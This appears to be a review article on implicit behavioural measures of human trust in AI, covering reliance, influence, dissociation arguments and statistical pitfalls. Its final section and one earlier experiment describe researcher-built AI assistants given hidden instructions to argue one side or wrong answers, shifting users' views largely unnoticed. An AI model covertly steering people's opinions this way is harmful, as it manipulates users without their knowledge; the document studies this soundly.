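# Implicit Behavioral Measures of Human Trust in AI and Their Validity

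## Trust, reliance and influence, and how each is measured

Implicit behavioural measures of trust in artificial intelligence (AI) are ways to infer how much a person trusts an AI system from their behaviour or bodily responses. Researchers time how long people hesitate before accepting a recommendation, count how often they check the system's work, track their eye movements and record their brain activity. The usual alternative is self-report, in which people answer questions about their trust. Much of the interest in implicit measures comes from the hope that they will detect effects of AI that people cannot or do not report.

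In a hypothetical experiment, an AI system advises a loan officer to refuse an application. The officer pauses for four seconds, refuses it, and later rates their trust in the system at five out of seven. Members of a control group, who use a plainer version of the system, also rate their trust at five on average but pause for only two seconds. The refusal is an action that matches the advice, while the rating is the officer's own report of an attitude. The longer pause could come from doubt, more careful reading or a longer text on the screen. These results don't show whether the system changed the decision, because the officer might have refused the application without any advice.

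### Trust as an attitude

Researchers very often take their definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of why people use automatic systems too much or too little. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Trust in this sense is a state of mind, so other people can't observe it directly.

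Many experiments on trust leave out vulnerability. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers and found that only 22 defined trust. Those 22 used eleven different definitions, of which three mentioned vulnerability. When participants lose nothing from a wrong answer, researchers may be measuring confidence, which doesn't require a stake, and reporting it as trust.

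Some philosophers object to studying trust in AI at all, because they think genuine trust requires a party capable of goodwill. On their view, people can rely on an AI system much as they rely on a chair, but they cannot trust it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) reply in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that even if this is right, people do treat AI systems as things they can trust, so psychologists can study that attitude whether or not it makes sense.

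The attitude that Lee and See call trust is one step in a longer process, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman set out in 1995 in a model of trust within organisations. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) uses the model's six components to classify measures. A person first judges how trustworthy the other party is. For a human colleague, they judge ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See's equivalents for machines are the system's performance, the process by which it works and the purpose it was built for. The person's general propensity to trust, which comes from culture, personality and past experience, influences this judgment. The result is trust itself, a willingness to depend on the other party. The person weighs this willingness against the risk they perceive. If trust outweighs the risk, they act, a step called "risk-taking in relationship".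 The outcome, good or bad, changes how trustworthy the other party looks next time.

Trust is only one of the six components, so a change in behaviour can start with another component in the sequence. The loan officer might follow the system on a small loan and override it on a large one without any change in attitude. The 1995 model also places trust slightly nearer to action than Lee and See do, because a willingness to be vulnerable is close to an intention. A person can answer "Would you follow this system's advice?" differently from "Do you expect this system to help you?"

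### Reliance with and without trust

Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice or leaving a task to it, whatever one thinks of the system. For simplicity, Lee and See described it as switching automation on or off, but noted that it often comes in degrees. Kohn and colleagues reserve "compliance" for acting on a recommendation or an alarm and "reliance" for leaving the system alone while it raises no alarm, whereas reliance in the broad sense covers both. Vereschak and colleagues define reliance in one passage as following a recommendation and in another as asking for one. Usage varies a good deal, so a reader comparing two studies has to check what each one counted.

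People can rely on automation without trusting it. An operator watching several screens may leave one to the automation because they have no attention to spare, and Kohn and colleagues warn that heavy workload or poor training can produce reliance in people who distrust the system. Lack of an alternative can have the same effect. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained that AI was "terrible at math" but used it anyway, and one explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Such interviews show that people sometimes rely on AI they distrust, but not how common this is.

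It is just as common for people to trust a system and not rely on it. A driver may trust the navigation system completely and still take another road to pass a petrol station or for the view. They may also trust the system a great deal but trust their own knowledge of the area slightly more. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Lee and Moray in which operators did not use automation when their trust in it fell below their confidence in themselves. Vereschak and colleagues give the example of a patient who trusts a doctor's proposed treatment but cannot afford it. A researcher who saw only the patient's refusal would attribute it to distrust.

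### Influence

Influence is the difference between a person's judgment or action with an AI system and what it would have been without the system. This is a causal quantity, so it cannot be measured from a single observation of a person. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that counting how often people agree with an AI does not show how its advice affected them. Such a count does not distinguish a person who gave way to the advice from one who already held the same view.

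One remedy is to record people's decisions before and after they see the advice, then measure how often those who first disagreed with it switch to it. Vereschak and colleagues call this the switch ratio. Of the 25 papers in their survey that used records of behaviour, three calculated it.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a before-and-after design of this sort in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, and in their first experiment a chatbot swayed people who distrusted it. Students answered thirty questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. For 37 of the students, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer every time. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the student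 had originally chosen. The students adopted its answer 61% of the time, while the researchers' estimate of switching by chance averaged 40%. Yet in a survey afterwards, the same students rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among students whose assistant had been right in the first four conversations.

The chance figure was calculated from how unsure the students said they were, not measured in a group that reconsidered the final question without an assistant. The averages also don't show whether the students who switched were the same ones who gave the lowest ratings. A later experiment in the series, with final questions that people had answered confidently and correctly, gave weaker evidence in the same direction. In 21% of final conversations, people agreed with an assistant that had the same record of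 errors, compared with a chance level of about 3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study of moral advice in which people likewise reported less trust in AI advisers than in human ones but revised their judgments about equally after hearing from either. They add that researchers disagree about whether to call such a revision trusting behaviour or persuasion. The same result can therefore appear in the literature as evidence about either trust or influence.

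### Three families of measures

Kohn and colleagues searched the literature on automation and grouped the measures they found by type. They count 30, but their tables list 29 (16 self-report, nine behavioural and four physiological). For nearly every measure, they also name the component of the 1995 model it reflects.

Twelve of the sixteen self-report measures cover trust itself, and seven of those twelve mix it with perceived trustworthiness, for instance by asking both whether people trust a system and whether it is reliable. Vereschak and colleagues advise against using perceived trustworthiness as a stand-in for trust, since a person can consider a system trustworthy without making themselves vulnerable to it. Everett and colleagues, however, doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two, because people who say they trust a system often mean partly that it performs well.

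The behavioural family looks quite different:

| Behavioural measure | What the researcher records | Component of the 1995 model |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance or agreement rate | How often the person follows recommendations or alarms | Risk-taking |
| Reliance (narrow sense) | How often the person leaves the system in control when it raises no alarm | Risk-taking |
| Delegation | Whether the person hands over a task they could do themselves | Risk-taking |
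| Intervention | How often the person takes control back | Risk-taking |
| Verification | How often the person double-checks the system | Risk-taking |
| Decision time | How long the person takes to decide about the system's advice | Risk-taking |
| Stakes in a trust game | How much money the person sends to the system as a partner | Risk-taking |
| Combined team performance | How well the person and the system do together | Outcomes |
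| Response time | How fast the person reacts to an event in the system's part of the task | None given |

Seven of the nine thus reflect risk-taking. Kohn and colleagues concede that, strictly speaking, these do not measure trust, because perceived risk and other circumstances also affect whether people act on their trust. For this reason, Vereschak and colleagues would like researchers to call them "trust-related behavioural measures". It can also be unclear whether a higher value means more trust or less, since by convention fast decisions and slow reactions both count as signs of trust. Verification is similarly ambiguous. Researchers usually interpret it as distrust, but Visser and colleagues discuss a view on which trust and distrust are separate dimensions. On this view, a person can be high in both, and will then use a system eagerly while monitoring it closely. Visser and colleagues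 acknowledge that few studies have tested this.

Some experiments measure trust with both questions and behaviour. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) had participants answer three questions about trust, including one about whether the AI's information was correct, and play a trust game. Each participant had 100 points and could send any number of them to the AI, which received three times that amount and decided how much to return. The number sent was the behavioural measure of trust. But participants had also learned that the AI aimed to maximise its own points. Anyone who believed this had good reason to send nothing, even if they thought the AI's information was correct. Whether sending points was worthwhile depended on the AI's generosity, which none of the three questions covered.

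In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read an AI's written reasoning and flag errors in it. They also say whether they agree with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. The design draws on Lee and See's account, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour, but a change at one stage does not necessarily lead to a change at the next.

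The physiological measures are skin conductance, heart rate, eye tracking and recordings of brain activity. Kohn and colleagues link all four to trust itself, which seems too strong. They describe eye tracking as a bodily version of monitoring or verification, but their table of behavioural measures lists verification under risk-taking. Recording where people look with a camera does not make looking a more direct measure of their attitude. Kohn and colleagues are more cautious about skin conductance and heart-rate variability, and advise against using either as a main measure of trust until there is better evidence.

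### What "implicit" means

A measure is implicit when researchers use behaviour or physiology to infer a mental state without asking people about it. All the behavioural and physiological measures in the inventory fit this definition, from the choice to delegate a task to a change in skin conductance. Tests of attitudes based on how fast people sort words are also implicit, although the inventory lists none.

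"Indirect" is a wider term that describes how a researcher gets from an observation to a conclusion. For example, a researcher who asks people how accurate a system is and treats the answer as a sign of trust is measuring trust indirectly, even though the method is a questionnaire. Kohn and colleagues list such items and caution against depending on them alone.

An attitude is unconscious if the person who holds it is unaware of it. Implicit measures can also capture conscious attitudes. A nurse who double-checks a dose that an AI recommended, for example, knows that she is checking and could explain why. Similarly, few people can control how much their palms sweat, but people with sweating palms usually know that they are nervous. To show that an attitude is unconscious, a researcher needs separate evidence that people are unaware of it. Kohn and colleagues suggest that brain recordings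 can capture "implicit attitudes" free of the biases in self-report, but researchers cannot tell from a recording alone whether the person would have described the same attitude in answer to a good question.

Some measures labelled behavioural are also close to self-report. In *A race to belief* (2025), participants moved a slider between complete preference for an AI and complete preference for a human, and the study used the slider's position as a behavioural measure of trust. Stating a preference this way is very close to answering a questionnaire. The time participants took is a better example of an implicit measure, and the study treats it as a sign of mental effort and conflict over the decision.

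### Weaknesses of trust questionnaires

Questionnaires are cheap, suit almost any task and let researchers ask about the attitude itself. But filling one in halfway through a task interrupts the task, which can change how people approach it and worsen their performance. The added burden can also distort the answers. Kohn and colleagues cite a study in which repeated use of a six-item workload questionnaire increased people's workload by 18%.

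Researchers who ask about trust only at the end avoid interrupting people but depend on their memory. A single final rating also hides changes in trust during the task. The loan officer's five out of seven could mean steady, moderate trust or high trust that collapsed after an error and partly recovered. To capture such changes, some researchers have people report at frequent intervals only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

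The wording and design of the scales also cause problems. The most popular published scale, the twelve-item Checklist for Trust from 2000, has a positivity bias, which means it tends to produce favourable ratings, and it is less sensitive than some other scales. If ratings are already high, a real difference between two groups is harder to detect.

Questions that researchers write for their own study are even more common. An earlier review that Kohn and colleagues cite found custom rating scales or sliders in 31% of the measures it examined, most of them with a single question. Adapting an established questionnaire is not much safer if nobody tests the new version. Of the 32 papers in Vereschak and colleagues' survey that used questionnaires with several items, 19 had changed an existing one. Eight of those did not describe the changes, and the survey found no validation of the changes. The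 lack of testing may be a bigger problem than the use of a single question. Single questions from well-tested scales often predict outcomes about as well as the full scale, but most custom questions have not been tested.

These faults are a reason to doubt that equal ratings mean equal trust, but they are not evidence that a pause or a glance measures trust any better. Kohn and colleagues recommend checking behavioural measures against validated questionnaires, because the same behaviour can have many causes.

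### Reliability and validity

Four terms describe how well these measures work. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the state it is meant to measure rather than something else. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a later outcome. Incremental validity is how much a measure improves a prediction already based on other measures, such as a questionnaire.

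The loan officer's pause is a reliable measure if officers who hesitate longer than their colleagues today do so again next week. Its construct validity depends on whether the extra two seconds come from doubt about the system or from having more text to read. The pause has predictive validity if it forecasts which officers will later override the system, and incremental validity only if it improves on a forecast from their trust ratings alone.

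## What follows when behaviour changes and self-reports do not

The loan officers who used the AI system paused for twice as long as the control group, and both groups rated their trust at five out of seven. A researcher might conclude that the system affected the officers without their noticing. Psychologists call such a pattern, in which one measure changes between conditions and another does not, a dissociation. The argument from a dissociation to hidden influence has four premises:

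1. The AI condition changed the signal (here, the length of the pause).
2. Self-reports did not change.
3. The signal measures trust or influence.
4. The self-reports would have changed if people had known of the effect.

Therefore, the AI influenced people without their knowing it.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, at least for the group as a whole. Premises 1 and 2 usually concern averages, so they don't show which officers the system influenced.

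### Whether the signal changed

If researchers randomly assign officers to the two systems and the pauses differ by more than chance would explain, the system caused the difference. That is influence in a narrow sense, but most researchers want to know whether the system changed officers' judgment. Concluding that it did also requires premise 3.

The main threat to premise 1 is a false positive, because researchers who record many signals have many chances to find one that differs. If they test ten unrelated signals at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will differ significantly even if the AI has no effect.

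Psychologists have had trouble with this premise before. In 1996, Bargh and colleagues claimed that exposing students to words about old age changed their later behaviour without their awareness (Replication Index, *Elderly Priming*, 2026). *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes*, a critique of methods in this field, cites several replication studies in which such effects disappeared.

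AI advice is much harder to overlook than a few words in a puzzle, so it is more plausible from the start that it changes behaviour. Researchers can also choose one signal in advance and repeat the experiment. The premise that behaviour changes is probably the easiest of the four to establish.

### Why an unchanged questionnaire is weak evidence

In most studies, "self-reports did not change" means only that they did not change significantly. Suppose that an AI system lengthens pauses and lowers trust ratings by the same amount, 0.3 standard deviations (d = 0.3), and that a study has 40 people in each group. Each test then has a power of about 26%, which means that it will detect the effect in about a quarter of such studies. If the two tests are independent, the results will look like this:

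| Significant difference in pauses? | Significant difference in ratings? | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 7% |
| Yes | No | 19% |
| No | Yes | 19% |
| No | No | 55% |

So 19% of studies would find that behaviour changed and self-reports did not, even though the two effects are equally large. Of the studies that found an effect on pauses, about three in four would find none on ratings. Both shares would be somewhat lower if the people who paused longest also gave the lowest ratings, because the two tests would then tend to give the same result. Even with about 175 people per group, which gives each test 80% power, 16% of studies would still find an effect on pauses and none on ratings.

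This problem has affected research on unconscious learning. In a typical experiment, people search for a letter T among many Ls. Some arrangements repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in those. Researchers then test whether people can recognise the repeated arrangements. If recognition is not significantly better than chance, they conclude that the learning was unconscious.

*Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) reviewed 73 such studies with 181 tests of awareness. About 78% of the tests found nothing significant, in line with the usual conclusion, but 21.5% were significant, and at most 5% should have been if nobody had recognised anything. When Vadillo and colleagues pooled the 96 tests that reported enough detail, they found a small but clear recognition effect of 0.31 standard deviations. The median sample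 was 16 people, which gives about a 21% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Even after they removed every test that had been significant on its own, an effect of 0.16 remained.

The two measures also differed greatly in precision. Researchers usually averaged search times over more than 500 trials but rarely asked more than 40 recognition questions. Studies of trust in AI often have a similar imbalance because researchers record a pause for every decision but ask a trust question only at the end.

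Vadillo and colleagues showed with a simulation how far this imbalance can mislead. They gave each of 1,000 simulated people a single amount of knowledge, *s*, which determined both scores:

- Gain in speed (milliseconds) = 100*s* + 30*e*₁
- Recognition score = 0.3*s* + *e*₂

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are separate random errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, and *s* has a mean and standard deviation of 1. The first score mostly reflects knowledge, while the second is mostly error. The simulated people gained 100 milliseconds on average. Those who scored zero or below on recognition still gained about 70 milliseconds, so they looked like unconscious learners, although the same knowledge produced both scores.

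Researchers can wrongly infer unconscious influence when they analyse only the participants who seem unaware. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* attributes this error to regression to the mean. People with very low scores on a noisy test have often been unlucky and would tend to score higher if they took it again. In one experiment the paper discusses, the awareness test had a reliability of only 0.15. An AI researcher would face the same problem if they kept only the participants who denied being influenced and then found that their behaviour had changed.

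An unchanged average can also hide changes in individuals. In *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026) simulated groups in which some people truly scored above chance and others below it, so the average was at chance although no individual was. Similarly, an AI system might raise trust among new loan officers and lower it among experienced ones, leaving the average unchanged. Lublinsky and colleagues recommend a test that also measures how widely the scores spread. They can calculate the spread that pure guessing would produce. Nobody can do this for trust ratings, but a researcher could at least compare the spread in the AI group with that in the control group.

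A null result can still be informative if it is precise. With 40 people per group, an observed difference of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.44 standard deviations, which includes the effect of 0.3 in the example. With about 770 people per group, the interval shrinks to ±0.1, and a researcher can reasonably say that ratings hardly changed. Researchers can also calculate a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". When Vadillo and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for the recognition tests, most favoured no awareness, but none met the usual standard for strong evidence of it.

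### The indirect task advantage

Comparison with a behavioural measure can make even a precise self-report look less informative than it is. In *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020) studied experiments in which an image or word flashes on a screen too briefly to be seen clearly. In the direct task, people say which of two categories the hidden item belonged to, and they do little better than guessing. In the indirect task, they respond to a second, clearly visible item, and do so faster when it matches the hidden one. Researchers often infer that the response times contain more information about the hidden item than people's answers do. Meyen and colleagues call this supposed difference an indirect task advantage and argue that the usual evidence does not establish it.

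The problem is that researchers analyse the two tasks differently. For the direct task, they count how often a single answer is right. For the indirect task, they test whether two averages differ, and with enough trials even a tiny difference can be detected.

Meyen and colleagues illustrate this with the weights of newborn babies. Boys weigh slightly more than girls on average, so someone who knows only a baby's weight can guess its sex correctly about 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. If the same person uses the same information to report the weights instead, and a researcher averages them over 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys, the two averages will differ clearly.

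For a fair comparison, researchers also turn the response times into guesses. They find each participant's median response time, label every faster trial "match" and every slower trial "no match", and count how many labels are right. Both tasks then yield a percentage of correct answers.

In 2014, ten Brinke and colleagues reported that people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously. Participants were right 49.6% of the time when they judged directly whether suspects were lying, but pictures of the suspects affected how fast they sorted words about lying and honesty. When two other researchers used these response times to classify the suspects, the classifications were right only 50.6% of the time, which was not significantly better than the direct judgments.

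Meyen and colleagues also repeated the behavioural part of a well-known 1998 experiment on hidden numbers. Their 24 participants responded 12 milliseconds faster when the numbers matched, a highly significant difference. Yet response times identified matches with only 54.9% accuracy, the same as direct answers about the hidden numbers.

Meyen and colleagues then estimated the same comparison for 15 influential studies, which had claimed an indirect advantage in 44 cases. Eight cases supported the claim, one showed a significant advantage for the direct task, and 35 were inconclusive. In the inconclusive cases, the original studies had not shown that the two tasks differed in sensitivity, but the tasks may still have differed. Meyen and colleagues had deliberately chosen assumptions that favoured an indirect advantage, which makes it more notable that only eight cases supported the claim.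 They accept that some experiments do show an indirect advantage, such as a 2002 study with coloured shapes.

### What a change in the signal means

Premise 3 is a separate problem, because even a perfectly reliable change in the pause may come from something other than trust, such as a longer text on the screen. A researcher can rule out text length by showing both groups the same text and telling only one group that it came from an AI. Any extra pause could still reflect curiosity or surprise, so this design does not establish that trust caused it.

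### The limits of introspection

Premise 4 assumes that people who know of an effect will report it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gave the classic reason to expect that people often don't know, arguing that they have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When people explain why they did something, they rely on general ideas about what is likely to cause such behaviour, so their explanation is right when the true cause is obvious.

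Part of their evidence was a review of experiments that measured both behaviour and self-reports. In one, people who were afraid of snakes heard what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed steady while they looked at pictures of snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were fake, but they did not report less fear. Most of the experiments reviewed found no significant difference in self-reports.

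This evidence has the same weakness as premise 2. Nisbett and Wilson treated non-significant differences in self-reports as a sign that people had nothing to report, and compared the two kinds of measure by how statistically reliable the effects were. Some of their other evidence does not depend on null results. In one experiment, people whose attitudes had measurably shifted said they had held the new view all along.

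Choice-blindness experiments also seem to show that people know little about their own decisions. In the first, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. They spoke up in only 13% of these trials. In the rest, they generally accepted the photograph and explained why they had chosen it.

But people may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people in total and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards, they told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected trials. Participants identified swaps they had not mentioned at the time, and their pupils had widened after both reported and unreported swaps. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people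 often detected the swap but hesitated to say so.

The researchers call this evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. In the first experiment, only 11 people had usable data for the trials without any report, and people who have just learned about a trick may overestimate what they noticed. Pupil widening is also an implicit measure, so a researcher who believed in unconscious detection could cite it as evidence for that view. The widening alone can't show whether someone who says nothing is unaware or just being polite.

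People can also miss a swap without being changed by it. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, showed participants false versions of their own ratings of faces. Participants failed to notice in about 41% of trials, but when later asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the false one in only 3%.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed a much wider range of research and found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences affect decisions. They set out four criteria for a test of awareness:

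- **Reliability:** factors that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to make a good impression, should not affect the answers either.
- **Relevance:** the question should concern the information that people actually used.
- **Immediacy:** researchers should ask during the behaviour or as soon as possible afterwards.
- **Sensitivity:** people should have the same cues when they answer as when they acted.

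One experiment that Newell and Shanks criticize is Nisbett and Wilson's, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to choose the pair on the far right, said they chose it for its quality, and denied that its position mattered. Newell and Shanks reply that people probably looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. If so, quality was their real reason, and position affected only the order in which they looked.

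This reply works less well for AI influence. Suppose the AI system highlights an applicant's low income and the officer refuses the loan because of that income. When asked why, the officer truthfully mentions income and denies that the system played any part. Newell and Shanks could say that the officer knows the reason for the decision. But if the officer would have approved the loan without the highlighting, the system changed the decision and the officer doesn't know it.

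Sher and Winkielman (2014) argued that Newell and Shanks understated the evidence for unconscious influences, and that the structure of the mind makes gaps between thinking and reporting likely. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agreed that nobody had established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but warned against concluding that unconscious influences don't exist. AI could therefore influence people without their noticing, but unchanged questionnaire answers are only weak evidence that it has.

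### Five explanations of an unchanged answer

Unawareness is one of at least five reasons why the loan officers' ratings might stay the same. The other four largely correspond to failures to meet Newell and Shanks's criteria.

| Explanation | What happened to the officers | How a researcher could check |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | The system affected them and they did not notice | Rule out the other four explanations |
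| Unwillingness | They noticed but didn't want to admit that software had swayed them | Collect the answers anonymously |
| A coarse scale | Their trust fell from 5.3 to 4.9 and they still ticked five | Use a finer scale or several questions |
| Bad timing | Their trust fell during a hard case and recovered before the questionnaire | Ask straight after the decision |
| A question about a different state | They doubted one recommendation, but the question was about the system in general | Ask about the state that the signal is supposed to reflect |

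The last explanation is especially important in research on AI, where the self-report is often a trust rating. Someone can know that an AI changed their mind and still trust it as much as before, so an unchanged trust rating does not show that they were unaware of the influence. To test whether people are aware of an influence, researchers have to ask about it.

### Ten general practitioners

*Unseen but Influential* (Hallaert, Albrecq and colleagues, 2026) reports a change in behaviour without a change in self-reports among ten general practitioners. Each doctor worked through two written cases in a mock patient-record system, which suggested diagnoses that the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-4. In one case, a pop-up reminded the doctor of their responsibility and asked whether they agreed with the diagnosis. The doctors could change the diagnosis in both cases.

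Three doctors changed the diagnosis both with and without the pop-up, three changed it in neither case, and the other four changed it only with the pop-up. In interviews afterwards, no doctor said they had noticed a difference between the two versions. Hallaert and colleagues suggest that the pop-up may have affected decisions without the doctors being aware of it.

The evidence for premise 1 is weaker than it first appears. Hallaert and colleagues report a p-value of .0455 from McNemar's test, which considers only the four doctors who behaved differently in the two cases. They used a version of the test that relies on an approximation, which is poor for so few people. If the pop-up made no difference, each doctor's behaviour would have been equally likely to differ in either direction, and the chance of all four differing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. The doctors'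 pupils widened more on average with the pop-up, but this difference was not significant either (p = .11, with eight doctors).

Premise 2 has almost no support, because nobody measured self-reports separately for the two versions. The doctors completed the user-experience questionnaire only for the version without the pop-up, and they rated their trust in the AI and its influence on them just once, so neither measure could show a difference between versions. Only the interviews could have revealed one, and a doctor who saw the pop-up may not have thought it worth mentioning.

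The experiment tests the influence of a pop-up that openly asked doctors to reconsider. If the effect is real, the pop-up made them less likely to accept the AI's suggestion. Even with a much larger sample, the experiment could not show hidden influence by an AI, because the doctors received an AI diagnosis in both cases.

### Delayed answers from a chatbot

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the opposite result, in which self-reports changed and behaviour did not. In the experiment, 240 people used a chatbot to complete three tasks, such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague. The chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it began each answer, depending on the participant's group.

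People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the answers less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). The groups did not differ significantly in how many prompts they sent or how often they copied or pasted text.

The failure to detect a change in behaviour has the same weaknesses as an unchanged questionnaire. It is therefore weak evidence for the conclusion one could draw by the logic of the four premises, that the delay changed people's opinions but not their behaviour. Tan and colleagues planned their sample to detect medium-sized effects. The effect on thoughtfulness was smaller than that, and they would have missed an equally large effect on prompting about one time in five. Only 13 people ever edited a prompt and 16 asked for a new answer, too few to reveal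 much about those actions. The counts also don't show how much people relied on the chatbot's ideas when writing their own responses.

The effect on self-reports also depended on the question. Ratings of trust did not change significantly with the delay, so a study that asked only about trust would have found no effect. But Tan and colleagues asked seven questions about quality, which increases the risk of a false positive. The result for thoughtfulness (p = .007) would barely remain significant after a standard correction for seven tests, and the result for usefulness (p = .028) would not.

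Tan and colleagues also asked whether people had noticed any delay. Almost a fifth of those who waited 20 seconds for every answer said no. They were very likely aware of the wait but may have considered it normal for a chatbot. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 45% said that it had little or no effect on them. The delay changed the average rating, but the people who reported an effect could have produced that change on their own, so these answers do not show that the delay influenced anyone unconsciously.

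### Comparing the two measures directly

To show that behaviour reveals something that self-reports miss, researchers need to make the two measures equally sensitive and then test the difference between them. Finding one significant result and one non-significant result is not enough.

Researchers should first collect both measures under similar conditions. If they time the loan officers' pauses on 40 applications, they should also ask about trust on those 40, with a scale fine enough to register small changes. Frequent questions may change how officers work, so another group should do the task without the questions.

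The measures may still differ in reliability, and random error makes any effect look smaller. Suppose the system changes the state behind both measures by 0.4 standard deviations. If the pauses have a reliability of 0.8 and the ratings 0.4, the observed effects should be about 0.36 and 0.25. Researchers can correct for this by dividing each observed effect by the square root of the measure's reliability.

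Researchers can also compare the sensitivity of pauses and ratings by using a change that people certainly know about, for example by telling some officers that the system is often wrong. If pauses still change more than ratings, a larger change in pauses elsewhere is not evidence that people are unaware. Vadillo and colleagues describe a version of the visual search experiment that uses photographs of natural scenes, in which researchers agree that people know what they have learned. The effect on search times was still almost six times as large as the effect on the awareness test (6.54 against 1.14 standard deviations).

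The second step is to express both results in the same unit and compare them. Researchers can use Meyen and colleagues' method to measure how often the pauses, and then the ratings, correctly identify which system an officer used, or they can compare the standardised effects. Suppose a study with 40 people per group finds an effect of 0.45 on pauses, which is just significant, and an effect of 0.15 on ratings, which is not. If the two measures are uncorrelated, the difference of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.92, so the result is not good evidence that the effects differ. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 350 people per group, twice as many as detecting a single effect of 0.3. If the measures are positively correlated, the study would need fewer people.

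Meyen and colleagues regard an indirect task advantage as necessary but not sufficient for a claim about unconscious processing. Officers whose pauses revealed more about the system's effect than their ratings did might still have known about the effect and preferred not to mention it.

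## Measuring AI influence from people's final judgments

Researchers can measure an AI system's influence by randomly assigning people to work with or without it, then comparing what the two groups conclude or do. They don't need to interpret pauses or ask people to explain themselves, and the comparison captures the system's influence whether or not anyone noticed it.

### What a randomised comparison estimates

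Nobody can observe the system's influence on a single loan decision, because the officer makes it either with the system or without it. But random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the system, so researchers can estimate the average difference:

average influence = mean outcome in the AI group − mean outcome in the control group

Suppose that 60% of officers with the system refuse an application, compared with 50% of officers without it. Apart from sampling error, the system raised refusals by 10 percentage points. It may have switched only 10% of officers, all from approval to refusal. But it could also have switched 50% from approval to refusal and 40% from refusal to approval, which would give the same refusal rates while changing 90% of the decisions.

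If the system never pushed anyone away from its own advice, it changed 10% of the decisions. In that case, 10 of every 60 officers who refused did so because of the system, but the comparison doesn't show which ones.

The meaning of the estimate also depends on the control group. If the control officers work alone, the estimate includes the effect of everything the system provides, such as extra information about the applicant. If they use a system that gives the same information without a recommendation, the estimate measures only the effect of the recommendation.

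### Writing assistants that take sides

Much of the research on unnoticed AI influence follows an experiment with writing assistants. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused for 0.75 seconds. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad.

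People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in a given sentence. Some of this was reliance, since they accepted 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant and wrote another 25% jointly with it. A survey afterwards is better evidence that their opinions changed. In the control group, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had praised it, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant moved opinion 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

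Few people seemed to notice that the assistant favored one side. Only 10% of those who shared its view, and 30% of those who held the opposite view, disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those who shared its view, 34% said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who didn't.

Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of both the assistant's opinion and its influence. The evidence that people were unaware of the influence is weaker. The shift from 35% to 45% could have come from as few as one person in ten changing their answer, and at least twice as many said that the assistant had influenced them, so most of the people who denied any influence may have been right.

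The survey has other weaknesses. People had to judge together whether a suggestion was reasonable and whether it was balanced, though a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced. The researchers also asked about people's original views only after the task, when the assistant had already slightly affected the answers. The group that "shared its view" therefore probably includes some people whose views the assistant had changed.

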